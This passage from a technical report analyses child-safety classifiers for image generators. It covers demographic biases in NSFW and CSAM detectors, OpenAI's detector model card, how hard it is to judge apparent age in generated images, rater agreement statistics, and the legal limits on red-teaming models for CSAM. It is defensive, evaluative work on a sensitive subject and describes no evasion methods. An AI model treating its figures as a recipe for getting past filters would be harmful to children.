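
| Group | Pictures | NSFW-CNN | CLIP-classifier | CLIP-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,037 | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 7,069 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 8,607 | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
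| Darker skin | 1,048 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 745 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 2,535 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Aged 30–64 | 2,980 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| Aged 65 or over | 223 | 0% | 0% | 5.8% |

All three classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men and lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. CLIP-classifier was 28 times as likely to flag a harmless picture of a woman as one of a man. It flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so its errors were mainly on pictures of people.

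Most of the flagged women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture most affected the result and found that women's faces often had a strong influence. In one picture, CLIP-classifier responded more to a woman's face than to a man beside her who was wearing much less. Bare skin also had some influence, and many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes.

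The size of the gap depends on which pictures are tested. On a second collection, with 3,611 pictures of women and 8,017 of men, CLIP-classifier flagged 5.1% of the pictures of women and 0.8% of those of men, while CLIP-distance flagged 1.2% of each. Part of the larger gap on the first collection may therefore come from the kinds of pictures of women that are common on the web.

Some rates also rest on very few pictures. NSFW-CNN flagged only one picture of a darker-skinned person and eight of children. The audit examined one trait at a time, so a difference by age could partly be a difference by sex. A CLIP-classifier that responded only to sex would still flag 12.3% of people aged 15–29 and 3.5% of those aged 30–64 if women made up 65% of the younger group and 16% of the older one. The proportion of women is unlikely to differ that much between the groups, but a smaller difference would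 explain part of the result.

Leu and colleagues measured how often the classifiers wrongly blocked harmless pictures. They could not measure how often the classifiers missed sexual ones, because they had no reliable test set and saw ethical problems in downloading one. The two error rates may be linked. A classifier that gives lower scores to all pictures of darker-skinned people would wrongly block fewer harmless pictures of them but also miss more sexual ones, so the group with the fewest blocked pictures would have the least protection.

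Leu and colleagues warn that when developers use such classifiers to clean training data, false positives that remove more pictures of women than of men can widen the existing shortage of women in image collections. CLIP-classifier removed young people's pictures most often, so cleaning with it could also change which ages a generator learns to associate with women, though the audit did not test this.

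### OpenAI's model card for a direct detector

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a direct detector for new CSAM with a model card, which describes how a model was built, how well it works and where it fails. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), this is the first model card for a CSAM classifier. The detector is free for approved organisations, which must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting centre.

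NCMEC helped OpenAI design, train and evaluate its detector. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, explain that the partnership gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases. The model card covers the removal of duplicate pictures, which matters because copies of training pictures in the test set would make the detector look more accurate than it is. The detector's main signal is for CSAM, and a separate signal indicates whether the material may be AI-generated.

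OpenAI evaluated the detector on a fixed test set and on pictures that users had uploaded. On the uploads, it estimated that the new detector would flag 48% fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). If the number of true finds is unchanged and the number of flags falls to 52% of the existing tool's, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. This would greatly reduce human reviewers' work, but it does not mean that the detector finds more abuse.

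Three companies tested the detector before its release, and each reported a different kind of figure:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. This is precision at a strict setting, and it leaves open how much the detector missed.
- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. A ban depends on company policy as well as on the picture, so this is only a rough guide to precision.
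- SafetyKit found that the detector caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall, but for one type of material.

OpenAI used the fixed test set to report results by estimated age, race and sex. The main signal flagged about 61.3% of the CSAM pictures tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the pictures tagged as Black, which is 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

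The detector also performs worse on pictures of the youngest children. This is a serious fault in a tool for finding abuse, but it matters less for leakage, where the hardest cases are figures who look like older teenagers. OpenAI has not tested the detector on video. It warns that precision on a fixed test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic, where abusive pictures are much rarer, and it has asked for shared, independent tests of CSAM detectors.

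Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the racial gap and expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They point out that other developers publish no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether those developers' detectors are better or worse. A company that switched to a rival product because of the 61.3% figure might get one with a larger gap.

They consider similar biases likely in other child-safety classifiers, citing the audit by Leu and colleagues among other studies. That audit supports this only indirectly, because it found more false positives for lighter-skinned people and did not measure misses. Their praise also involves a conflict of interest, because one of the five, Camille François, leads ROOST, whose free review software offered OpenAI's detector from the day of its release. Their criticism of the racial gap is more credible because it runs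 against that interest.

### How far to trust the racial gap

A gap of at least 23 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance unless the test set had very few pictures tagged as Black. With 100 such pictures, the margin of error on a recall of 61.3% would be about ±10 points. With 30, it would be about ±17 points, still too small to reach 84.5%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Rodriguez and colleagues object that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. Two children tagged as Black may have very different skin tones, and a detector responds to what is in the picture, such as colour and lighting. The labels also give little information about groups that the categories combine or leave out. NIST's use of region of birth has a similar weakness, because people born in the same region can look very different.

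Mistakes in tagging could make the measured gap too small or too large. Suppose 10% of the pictures tagged as showing Black children show children from other groups, for whom recall is 87%. Recall for Black children would then be (0.613 − 0.1 × 0.87) / 0.9, or 58%, below the published 61.3%. But if taggers were more likely to label a child as Black in a dark, blurred picture, the group would contain more pictures that are hard to judge whatever the child's skin colour, and the gap would look larger than it is.

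The groups may also differ in other ways, such as age. The detector does worse on the youngest children, so a group with more of them would have lower recall even if race had no effect. Suppose recall were 90% for older children and 50% for the youngest, whatever their race. A group's recall would fall to 61.3% only if the youngest made up 72% of its pictures. Age could therefore explain part of the gap, but only an extreme mix of ages would explain all of it. Comparing children of the same age in pictures of similar quality would be a better test than reasoning from averages.

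Finally, the test pictures come from cases that reached NCMEC, so Rodriguez and colleagues qualify their conclusion. If the test set resembles real abuse material, they say, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected. They expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as the UK's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently. Leaked pictures are less like the test set, since they may resemble ordinary adult content, so the gap for them could be larger or smaller.

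### How biases combine

The product rule for a two-part detector's recall applies to each group separately. If the two parts' errors are independent, the recall for group g is

R(g) = S(g) × C(g)

where S(g) is the recall of the sexual-content classifier and C(g) that of the child detector. The table uses invented figures to show two cases.

| | Sexual-content recall | Child-detector recall | Combined recall |
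|---|---|---|---|
| Biases add up: group 1 | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |
| Biases add up: group 2 | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Biases cancel: group 1 | 95% | 80% | 76% |
| Biases cancel: group 2 | 85% | 90% | 76.5% |

The combined gap is 17.5 points when both parts are 10 points worse for the same group, but it nearly disappears when they are worse for different groups, because each group is then affected by one weak part. A company that looked only at the final figures would see almost equal recall for the two groups and might not realise that it could improve both.

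The biases plausibly add up for Black children. A sexual-content classifier may give lower scores to pictures of darker-skinned people, and a child detector may overestimate Black children's ages if it was trained on the judgements of people who overestimate them. Neither bias is supported by direct evidence of the kind OpenAI's model card provides for its own detector, so a developer should measure both.

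When the two-part detector wrongly blocks pictures, the women-to-men error ratios of its two parts multiply. CLIP-classifier flagged 18.5% of harmless pictures of women and 0.66% of those of men. If a child detector wrongly flagged 10% of the women and 5% of the men, the two-part detector would block about 1.9% of the harmless pictures of women and 0.03% of those of men. A harmless picture of a woman would then be 56 times as likely to be blocked as one of a man.

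On a service that allows adult sexual content, whether a sexual picture is blocked depends almost entirely on the child detector. If the sexual-content classifier flags 95% of sexual pictures of both sexes, the same child detector would block about 9.5% of those showing women and 4.8% of those showing men. The rate for women would be about twice the rate for men, rather than 56 times, but many more adults would be affected.

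Adding a direct detector helps every group, though not equally. The two-part detector in the first two rows of the table misses 14.5% of the target pictures in group 1 and 32% in group 2. This example assumes that a direct detector misses 15.5% and 38.7%, the rates that follow from OpenAI's figures for the second-worst group and for pictures tagged as Black, respectively. If a flag from either detector is enough and their errors are independent, both detectors miss 2.2% in group 1 and 12.4% in group 2. The gap between the groups shrinks from 17.5 points to about 10, but group 2's risk of a miss rises from 2.2 times that of group 1 to 5.5 times. A company that reports only the smaller gap would omit this rise in relative risk.

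### More balanced training data

One remedy is to train detectors on more pictures of the groups on which they perform poorly. Developers can do this with ordinary photographs for an age estimator or a child detector, but it is much harder for a direct detector, because they cannot collect CSAM and depend on what child-protection organisations hold. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore regard the racial gap as a challenge for the whole field rather than for OpenAI alone.

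Developers can sometimes create the missing examples. When OpenAI found that its text classifier for hate speech was biased, it wrote template sentences containing insults and filled in either a demographic group, which made the example hateful, or a random object such as a blanket, which made it safe. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports that this reduced the bias "to some degree". Adding 69,000 such examples also raised a combined measure of precision and recall for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

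Examples that differ in only one trait are easier to make in text than in images, because changing one word leaves the rest of a sentence unchanged. For a child detector, the examples would be harmless portraits that differ only in skin colour or sex. But an image editor that changes one of these traits can also change apparent age, and the detector would then learn from wrong ages. Developers would need people to check the ages in the edited portraits, and those people may be biased too. Developers cannot use this method for a direct detector, because it would mean creating CSAM.

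### Different cut-offs for different groups

Developers could also change the cut-off instead of the detector. In the earlier example, the estimated ages were 2 years too high for one group and 2 years too low for the other. The table compares three rules.

| Cut-off | 17-year-olds who pass: ages overestimated | 17-year-olds who pass: ages underestimated | 30-year-olds flagged: ages overestimated | 30-year-olds flagged: ages underestimated |
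|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 for everyone | 2.3% | 0.04% | 1.0% | 16% |
| 27 for everyone | 0.4% | under 0.01% | 4.8% | 37% |
| 27 and 23 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Raising the cut-off for everyone protects children in the group the filter serves less well, but it also blocks more than a third of the 30-year-olds in the other group. Using a separate cut-off for each group makes both error rates equal between the groups, which seems the fairest result.

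The filter must first decide which group a generated person belongs to, which is difficult because there is no real person to ask and many people do not fit a single category. If software puts a 17-year-old from the first group in the second, the cut-off of 23 applies, and the chance of passing rises to 9%. If the software makes this mistake one time in ten, about 1.3% of the first group's 17-year-olds would pass, roughly three times the intended rate. A service would also have to defend blocking one picture and allowing another because its software assigned the two figures different races. Many people would reject this on principle, and it may be unlawful in some places.

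A single strict cut-off is easier to defend when the main aim is to catch childlike figures, provided the service chooses its age estimator by the results for the worst-served group rather than by the average. Steering the generator towards older-looking adults would reduce the number of blocked pictures in every group, but it would not help adults who want pictures of people who look as young as they do, so the service would still need to let them appeal.

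Developers also have to decide which rates should be equal across groups. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by Fime and academic partners which found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias in face recognition. Child detectors have the same problem. Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes, but the generator makes 1% of its women and 0.1% of its men look like children. Precision would be about 15% for women and 2% for men, so about 85% of the flagged pictures of women and 98% of the flagged pictures of men would be mistakes, even though recall and the false positive rate are the same for both.

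For leakage, equal recall across groups should come first, because a missed picture does the most damage. The false positive rate shows how often the detector wrongly flags pictures in each group. Buyers need both figures for each group at the cut-off they intend to use, along with the number of test pictures in each group. ROOST has begun independent research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detection tools. This research could provide such figures for detectors whose developers have not published them.

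## Whether detectors and human raters can judge age in generated images

An output filter checks generated images, so its error rates should come from tests on those. NIST can check an estimate of a real person's age against a visa record, but a generated person has no date of birth. Researchers can score a detector only against the age in the request or the judgement of human viewers, and these can differ for the same image.

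### Two standards, two error rates

Suppose someone requests a portrait of a 25-year-old woman, five out of six viewers think the woman in the resulting image is 16 or 17, and a detector flags it. The flag is a false positive if it is scored against the requested age, but a correct detection of leakage if it is scored against the viewers' judgement.

The difference grows over a whole test. Suppose a model is asked for 1,000 images of a 25-year-old, and viewers think the person looks under 18 in 50 of them. The detector flags 60 images, including 35 of those 50.

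| Standard | Images that count as showing a child | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested age | 0 | Cannot be calculated | 6.0% |
| Viewers' judgement | 50 | 70% | 2.6% |

If this test were scored against the requested age, a detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score, because every prompt asked for an adult. The requested age is useful for checking an image model, but only human judgement of how old the people look can show how many unintentionally childlike images a detector catches.

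Using several human raters requires a rule for combining their answers. If six viewers estimate a figure's age as 15, 16, 17, 17, 19 and 24, the average is exactly 18, which makes the figure an adult. But four of the six estimates are under 18, so a majority vote makes it a child.

*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* reports how the age estimator JAM performed on generated faces when its estimates were scored against the requested age. The results were more erratic than on photographs of real users and differed more between groups. The researchers attribute this mainly to the image models, but without human ratings they cannot rule out that JAM misjudged faces that people would judge correctly.

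### Why training on photographs may not be enough

An age estimator learns which visual patterns go with which ages in its training pictures. In photographs, fine lines and uneven skin are signs of age. Image models often produce smoother skin, which could lower the estimate. The lower estimate is an error only if the smoothness affects viewers less than it affects the software.

Generated people can also combine cues that rarely occur together in photographs, such as a teenager's face and an adult's build. A face-based estimator ignores the build, which viewers take into account. In *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, Hareli and David (2026) generated 72 chest-up pictures of young adults, using prompts that described them as thin, of middle weight or obese. They asked 606 people in the United States to judge one picture each.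 The thin figures looked 29.0 years old on average, the middle group 34.2 and the heaviest group 36.3. Thin figures again looked youngest in a second study with new pictures.

This is direct evidence that a word describing build can change a generated adult's apparent age by about five years. The cause is unclear, since viewers may associate thinness with youth, or the model may have drawn younger faces for thin people. The rating scale started at 16, so raters could not report a younger age.

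Drawings are harder still for software trained on photographs. Kireev and colleagues cite a study of 980 faces from children's book illustrations, in which age estimators trained on human faces performed poorly. Semi-realistic images fall between photographs and drawings, and an estimator may detect a face in one but be unable to judge its age.

### UnsafeBench

In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) compared how well safety classifiers work on web images and on AI-generated ones. They collected about 5,800 images from LAION-5B, a large web collection, and 7,100 from an online gallery of AI images. Three of the researchers labelled the images as safe or unsafe and sorted the unsafe ones into 11 categories, such as violence and sexual content.

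Seven of the eight classifiers tested cover sexual content, and the table gives their F1 scores for that category. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Classifier | Web images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
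| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

Five of the seven did worse on generated images. NSFW_Detector and NudeNet were trained on real-world images, while MultiHeaded, which did better on generated images, was trained only on generated ones. This suggests that training data explain part of the difference, but they don't explain all of it, since LLaVA, a general multimodal model, improved the most.

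F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images in each set. A classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of 0.84 if half the images were unsafe, but 0.76 if a quarter were. Some of the differences in the table could therefore come from the mix of images rather than from how they were made.

A follow-up experiment gives better evidence about style. Qu and colleagues took realistic images that three classifiers had judged correctly, made versions that looked increasingly like paintings, and removed any version whose content had changed. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the style became stronger, but only 17 original images remained in the test.

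In their measurements, the AI-generated images were on average noisier and more complex than the web images, which complicates the idea that generated images are simply smoother than photographs. The gallery contains many styles, so this average is weak evidence about skin in realistic portraits, but it is a reason to test the effect of smoothing rather than assume it.

Training on generated images helped. Qu and colleagues retrained LLaVA on four-fifths of their labelled images, and it scored 0.790 on generated images across all unsafe categories, compared with 0.665 for GPT-4V. Some of those test images came from the same collection as the training images, though, and the retrained model scored 0.675 on a separate collection that includes generated images. A detector trained on one set of generated images may therefore do much worse on another.

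*UnsafeBench* has no age labels, so it tests only the sexual-content part of a two-part detector. It shows that a detector's score on web images does not reliably predict its performance on generated ones, and the same may be true of child detectors.

### Tests of age software on generated faces

Wei and colleagues found that their age classifier, FairFace, put about 86% of the real faces in one photograph collection into the correct age group, compared with 71% of the generated faces in their main comparison. This gap does not prove that FairFace is worse at judging generated faces, because the photograph collection contains no children or adolescents and the researchers scored its answers for generated faces against the requested age.

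On real faces, FairFace mostly confused neighbouring age groups. This matters little for many uses, but if it confuses the 10–19 and 20–39 groups, it can classify an apparent minor as an adult.

For *Capturing variability in children’s faces*, Thierry, Uddenberg and colleagues (2025) generated 500 faces of children and had 585 adults estimate the ages of 25 faces each. The average estimates correlated at only 0.32 with the predictions of a model built from people's ratings of generated faces, compared with 0.61 for whether a face looked male. The researchers think the age correlation is low because the model covers the whole lifespan, while nearly all of these faces looked between 3 and 10. Software that easily separates children from pensioners can still be poor at ranking people of similar ages, which is what a filter has to do near 18.

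It is unclear from the available test whether multimodal models do better. *VLAgeBench* (2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.2 Vision estimate ages without special training. All three models' estimates changed with the wording of the question and showed demographic bias. The test used two collections of photographs rather than generated images, and the models are now several generations old.

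None of these studies scores a child detector against human judgements of generated people near 18, so its recall on leaked figures is unknown.

### What kappa measures

Human judgement is a good standard only if people largely agree. Kireev and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.98 for the two annotators who decided whether 10,000 web pictures showed a child. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

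κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same number of "child" labels as before, but at random. The annotators agreed on 99.4% of the images, and each marked about 17% as showing a child. Chance agreement is therefore 0.17² + 0.83², or about 72%, and kappa is (0.994 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or 0.98. The calculation uses the 63 disagreements that remained after the annotators discussed their differences, so the published figure appears to describe agreement after discussion, and independent agreement was probably lower.

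Even a kappa of 0.98 is little evidence that annotators agree about people near 18. Suppose only 200 of the 10,000 pictures showed someone of doubtful age, and all 63 disagreements were among them. The annotators would have agreed on 68.5% of the doubtful pictures. If each had marked half of these pictures as showing a child, kappa for this group would be (0.685 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.37. The overall kappa would still be high because the annotators agreed on the other 9,800 pictures, which would show people whose age is clearer, such as toddlers and the middle-aged.

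Kappa can also be low when raw agreement is high. In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017), four police employees and a researcher classified images from a completed criminal case. Pairs of coders agreed on 87% to 95% of the images, but kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.73. The pair with the lowest kappa would have agreed on about 79% of the images by chance, because most were not illegal. The coders had to judge whether an image was indecent as well as whether it showed a child, so these figures do not measure age judgement alone. In later discussions, the coders described adolescents' ages as especially hard to judge, and one thought she might classify borderline images differently on different days.

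### Agreement depends on the range of ages

When raters give an age in years, researchers often report reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the faces:

reliability = variance between faces / (variance between faces + variance of raters' errors)

If raters' errors have a standard deviation of 3 years and the faces' ages have a standard deviation of 14 years, reliability is 196 / (196 + 9), or 0.96. If equally accurate raters judge faces that are all close to 18, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, reliability is 2.25 / (2.25 + 9), or 0.20.

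Studies of generated faces fit this pattern. In *Testing for individual differences in the effects of men’s physical attractiveness*, 20 women judged the ages of 200 generated male faces that varied widely in age, and their ratings had a reliability of 0.98. Thierry and colleagues found a reliability of only 0.53 between people who judged generated children. Part of the difference probably comes from the statistics used, because the 0.98 is for the women's combined ratings, which are more reliable than one person's.

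When Thierry and colleagues showed people some of the same faces twice, each person's two estimates agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.94, but estimates differed from person to person. Asking one careful person twice would not reveal that disagreement.

Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *The Dartmouth Database of Children's Faces* reports reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.99 for age estimates of 80 photographed children, but the estimates averaged 9.2 years and the children's true ages averaged 9.8.

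### Judging older teenagers from photographs

Forensic researchers study age judgement because investigators often have only a photograph of an unidentified victim. In *How old was she?*, Norja, Karlsson and colleagues (2022) asked 869 people, mostly young adults in Finland, to estimate the ages of 240 people aged 12 to 18 from photographs, and then the probability that each was 18 or over. Participants overestimated age by 3.5 years on average.

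| True age | Average estimate | Average perceived chance of being 18 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 17.7 | 34% |
| 16 | 19.9 | 49% |
| 17 | 20.5 | 54% |
| 18 | 22.0 | 63% |

The perceived chance of being an adult was only nine percentage points higher for 18-year-olds than for 17-year-olds, so viewers evidently see no clear boundary at 18.

The 3.5-year overestimate is not an error in the same sense for a generated person, but it can still affect testing. If a model generates a figure who closely resembles a real 16-year-old, about half of viewers may take the figure for an adult. A test set labelled by majority vote could then count the image as harmless.

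Expertise helps little in judging age. In Norja and colleagues' study, people who had worked with adolescents overestimated age by 3.25 years, compared with 3.60 years for the others. Ferguson and Wilkinson (2017), in *Juvenile Age Estimation from Facial Images*, found no benefit from working or living with children. Their 504 participants gave the exact age 16.5% of the time and came within a year 42.8% of the time. The faces were aged 0 to 16, so the study did not test the boundary at 18. Kloess and colleagues describe an earlier test in which pathologists, paediatricians and gynaecologists did poorly at judging whether people in pornographic images were under 18, as did lay people, and the specialists were no better.

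A 2014 pilot study, *The juvenile face as a suitable age indicator in child pornography cases*, reached the more optimistic conclusion that visual estimates are reasonably accurate up to the age of 18. Experts judged photographs of 50 girls and young women aged 10 to 19 with an average error of 1.63 years, compared with 1.47 years for software. But if the experts' errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, they would judge about 31% of 17-year-olds to be 18 or over. An average error small enough to be useful for estimating a victim's age can therefore still be too large for deciding whether someone is under 18.

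Age is also hard to judge from facial measurements. In *Can facial proportions taken from images be of use for ageing*, Cattaneo, Obertovà and colleagues used facial proportions to put 60.3% of photographs into the correct age group. According to Ferguson and Wilkinson, the groups were 6, 10, 14 and 18 years, and the four-year gaps may have made them easier to tell apart. Age estimates based on such measurements would be even less certain for a generated face, because its proportions need not match those of a real person of any age.

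### What a sound test set would need

A test set for child detectors can use lawful, non-sexual images, such as clothed portraits and full-length pictures of people at work. It should include many figures who look between about 14 and 25. Raters should not see the prompt that produced an image, and they must be able to choose ages well below 18.

Each image needs several raters, especially near the boundary between minor and adult. Suppose 60% of all viewers would take a figure for a minor. A majority of three randomly chosen raters would share that view only 65% of the time, compared with 73% for nine raters and 85% for 25. If 90% of viewers would take the figure for a minor, three raters would reach the majority view 97% of the time. A developer could therefore start with a few raters for every image and add more where they disagree.

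Some images will remain uncertain however many people look at them, and researchers should report these as a separate class. Kireev and colleagues left their 63 disputed pictures out of the benchmark, which gives cleaner labels but removes some of the cases that matter most for leakage. A detector that is right about 95% of 900 clear images and 60% of 100 doubtful ones has an overall accuracy of 91.5%, but leaving out the doubtful images raises the published figure to 95%.

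The test set should also keep the individual ratings, because a majority vote is too lenient for some uses. If a third of raters think a figure is a minor, the majority label is "adult", but a service should not release a sexual image of that figure. With the individual ratings, a developer can set a stricter limit on the share of raters who see a minor and recalculate the detector's recall.

Results should be reported separately for photographic, semi-realistic and drawn images, and for each sex and range of skin tones. The test images should also vary in facial expression. Smiling made teenagers look older in Norja and colleagues' photographs, but it made generated adults look younger in Hareli and David's first study. Smiling can affect software too. In *Biases in human perception of facial age are present and more exaggerated*, most of the AI systems made larger errors on young women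 who were smiling than on those with neutral expressions.

Three styles, two sexes and three ranges of skin tone make 18 combinations. With 100 childlike figures in each, a recall of 80% would have a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. Adding the same number of adult-looking figures to measure false positives brings the total to 3,600 images, or 36,000 ratings at ten per image. That is realistic, since Norja and colleagues analysed 31,849 age estimates from a single online survey.

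## Testing a model before release without producing illegal images

Developers can test a detector on ordinary portraits, but they also need to know how often their model draws an adult as a child in a sexual image. Engineers usually measure a harmful ability by red teaming, or prompting the model as a hostile user might and inspecting the results. Red teaming a model for CSAM is a crime in the United States and several other jurisdictions. In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) explain that even a failed attempt is unlawful there, whatever the tester's intent.

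Careful wording does not solve the problem for leakage, because a lawful request for an adult produces the illegal image. A developer that runs thousands of such requests to count the failures can hardly argue that it did not expect any.

Legal uncertainty holds back specialists too. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that Thorn would do more red teaming if it knew which parts of the work were legally risky. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers must wait for feedback from partners authorized to store and review CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders ignore such limits. Companies qualify their promises accordingly. McDowell (2026), in *Our Approach to Child Safety*, writes that the video-generation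 company Runway tests its models "to the extent legally permissible".

### The British scheme for authorised testers

The UK has passed a law that could make direct testing legal. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that create defences for people the minister has authorised to test technology. They may investigate whether someone made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or test whether a tool could be used for that purpose. The second kind of test matters more for leakage because it covers image generators that nobody designed for abuse. In a policy paper, the UK government explains that the bill originally covered only investigations of generators built for abuse. One of its arguments for the wider power is that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail".

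The defences can cover making, distributing and possessing indecent pseudo-photographs of children, and possessing prohibited drawings. An authorised tester could therefore count leaked figures in both realistic and drawn images. The regulations may attach conditions and fees to an authorisation, and may make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine.

When ministers announced the plan in November 2025, they expected technology companies and child-safety charities to be authorised to test models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Some campaigners said more was needed. Section 111 permits testing but does not require any developer to do it.

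Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until a minister makes the regulations and authorises a tester under them. As of late August 2026, no minister appears to have made the regulations. Without them, a British developer that tests its model directly takes the same legal risk as before.

### Proposals in the United States

In September 2025, Mithani found no federal protection for testers. The law was still an obstacle for Vinith Suriyakumar in July 2026, when he said in MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* that "we cannot use the de facto means of evaluation". Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws on possessing CSAM, but a state exemption is no defence to a federal charge.

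Pfefferkorn proposes a narrow safe harbour, a statute that would shield testers from prosecution if they met certain conditions. To reduce the risk of offenders posing as safety staff, it would protect only a company's employees and contractors. The Justice Department could act faster by publishing a letter that promises not to prosecute, much as its 2022 policy did for good-faith security researchers under the federal anti-hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one, so they are a weak basis for a permanent testing programme. Legal protection for testers also faces a political obstacle, according to Pfefferkorn, because some in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies. In January 2026, Pfefferkorn called for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*.

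One of several related bills, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would encourage developers to find, remove and report known CSAM in their training data (Senator Cornyn, *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, 2025). Developers who followed a voluntary NIST framework would get limited protection from civil lawsuits. This protection would not help a tester, who works with a model's output and fears criminal charges. The bill had made no progress since its introduction in July 2025, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025).

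In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would protect approved cloud companies from criminal charges when they store CSAM for police forces and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's summary, *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The bill limits immunity to companies under contract, which is close to Pfefferkorn's condition, though it does not concern model testing.

The *SAFE AI Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, would have federal officials determine whether AI models comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI, including its guidance on sexual images made without consent. Officials would need lawfully gathered evidence of what a model can produce.

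### Proxy tests on harmless subjects

A proxy test replaces the illegal part of a picture with something harmless and measures how often the model produces the combination. Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses and counted the attempts a user needs. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

Q = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

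rounded up. Suppose a safeguard cuts r from 40% to 10%. Q then rises from 6 to 29, which sounds like a large improvement. If each picture takes ten seconds, however, the safeguard costs the user only about four minutes.

Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer could aim to keep a user from succeeding for a very long time, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per picture, the user could make about 63 million attempts in that time, so r would have to be below roughly one in 21 million. No practical sample could confirm a rate that low, so a proxy test can show that a safeguard is weak but not that it is strong enough.

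The choice of proxy also affects the result. A test using children in glasses shows whether a model can combine two concepts, but it does not trigger safeguards aimed at sexual content, such as refusals or an output filter. A model could therefore combine the harmless pair and still block most sexual requests. The harmless pair should also be about as rare in the training data as the illegal one, because a model that has seen many children in glasses can reproduce that combination without having to combine the concepts itself.

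### Measuring abilities separately

As Mithani describes it, Thorn tests separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult. If the model can do both, Thorn assumes that it can also produce sexual images of children, so the tester never has to request them.

This test is a good warning because it takes little work and errs toward caution. It is almost no use for assessing leakage on a service that allows adult sexual content, because nearly every capable model would fail and the result doesn't show how often leakage happens. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a model that draws small children badly may still draw a convincing seventeen-year-old.

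The half of the test that involves adults carries the same legal risk as a direct test for leakage. If the model leaks once in 1,000 pictures, a test of 50 pictures has about a 5% chance of producing at least one leak, and a test of 500 has a 39% chance. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping this half small, or by inferring the ability from the sexual content in the training data.

### Auditing apparent age in ordinary portraits

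The closest lawful substitute for a leakage test is to request images of clothed adults in everyday scenes and count how many look under 18. The requests should name each sex and a range of ethnic groups, jobs, builds and hairstyles, but use no word that suggests youth, so that any childlike appearance is leakage.

The main weakness is that a rate measured on ordinary portraits may not hold for sexual images. The model learned the two kinds of picture from different parts of its training data, with different captions and probably a different mix of ages. A single word can change the result greatly, as "angry" did in the portraits Wei and colleagues tested. The words in sexual requests could change the share of young-looking figures just as much, in either direction.

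A developer can get some idea of the risk by comparing the rate of childlike appearance across office clothes, sports kit and evening dress, and across photographs and drawings. If the rate hardly changes, it is more reasonable to expect a similar rate in other images. If it varies tenfold, these tests can't predict the rate for sexual images, and the developer should rely on a strict output filter or not allow such images at all. A high rate in ordinary portraits is a good reason to delay release, however much the rate varies.

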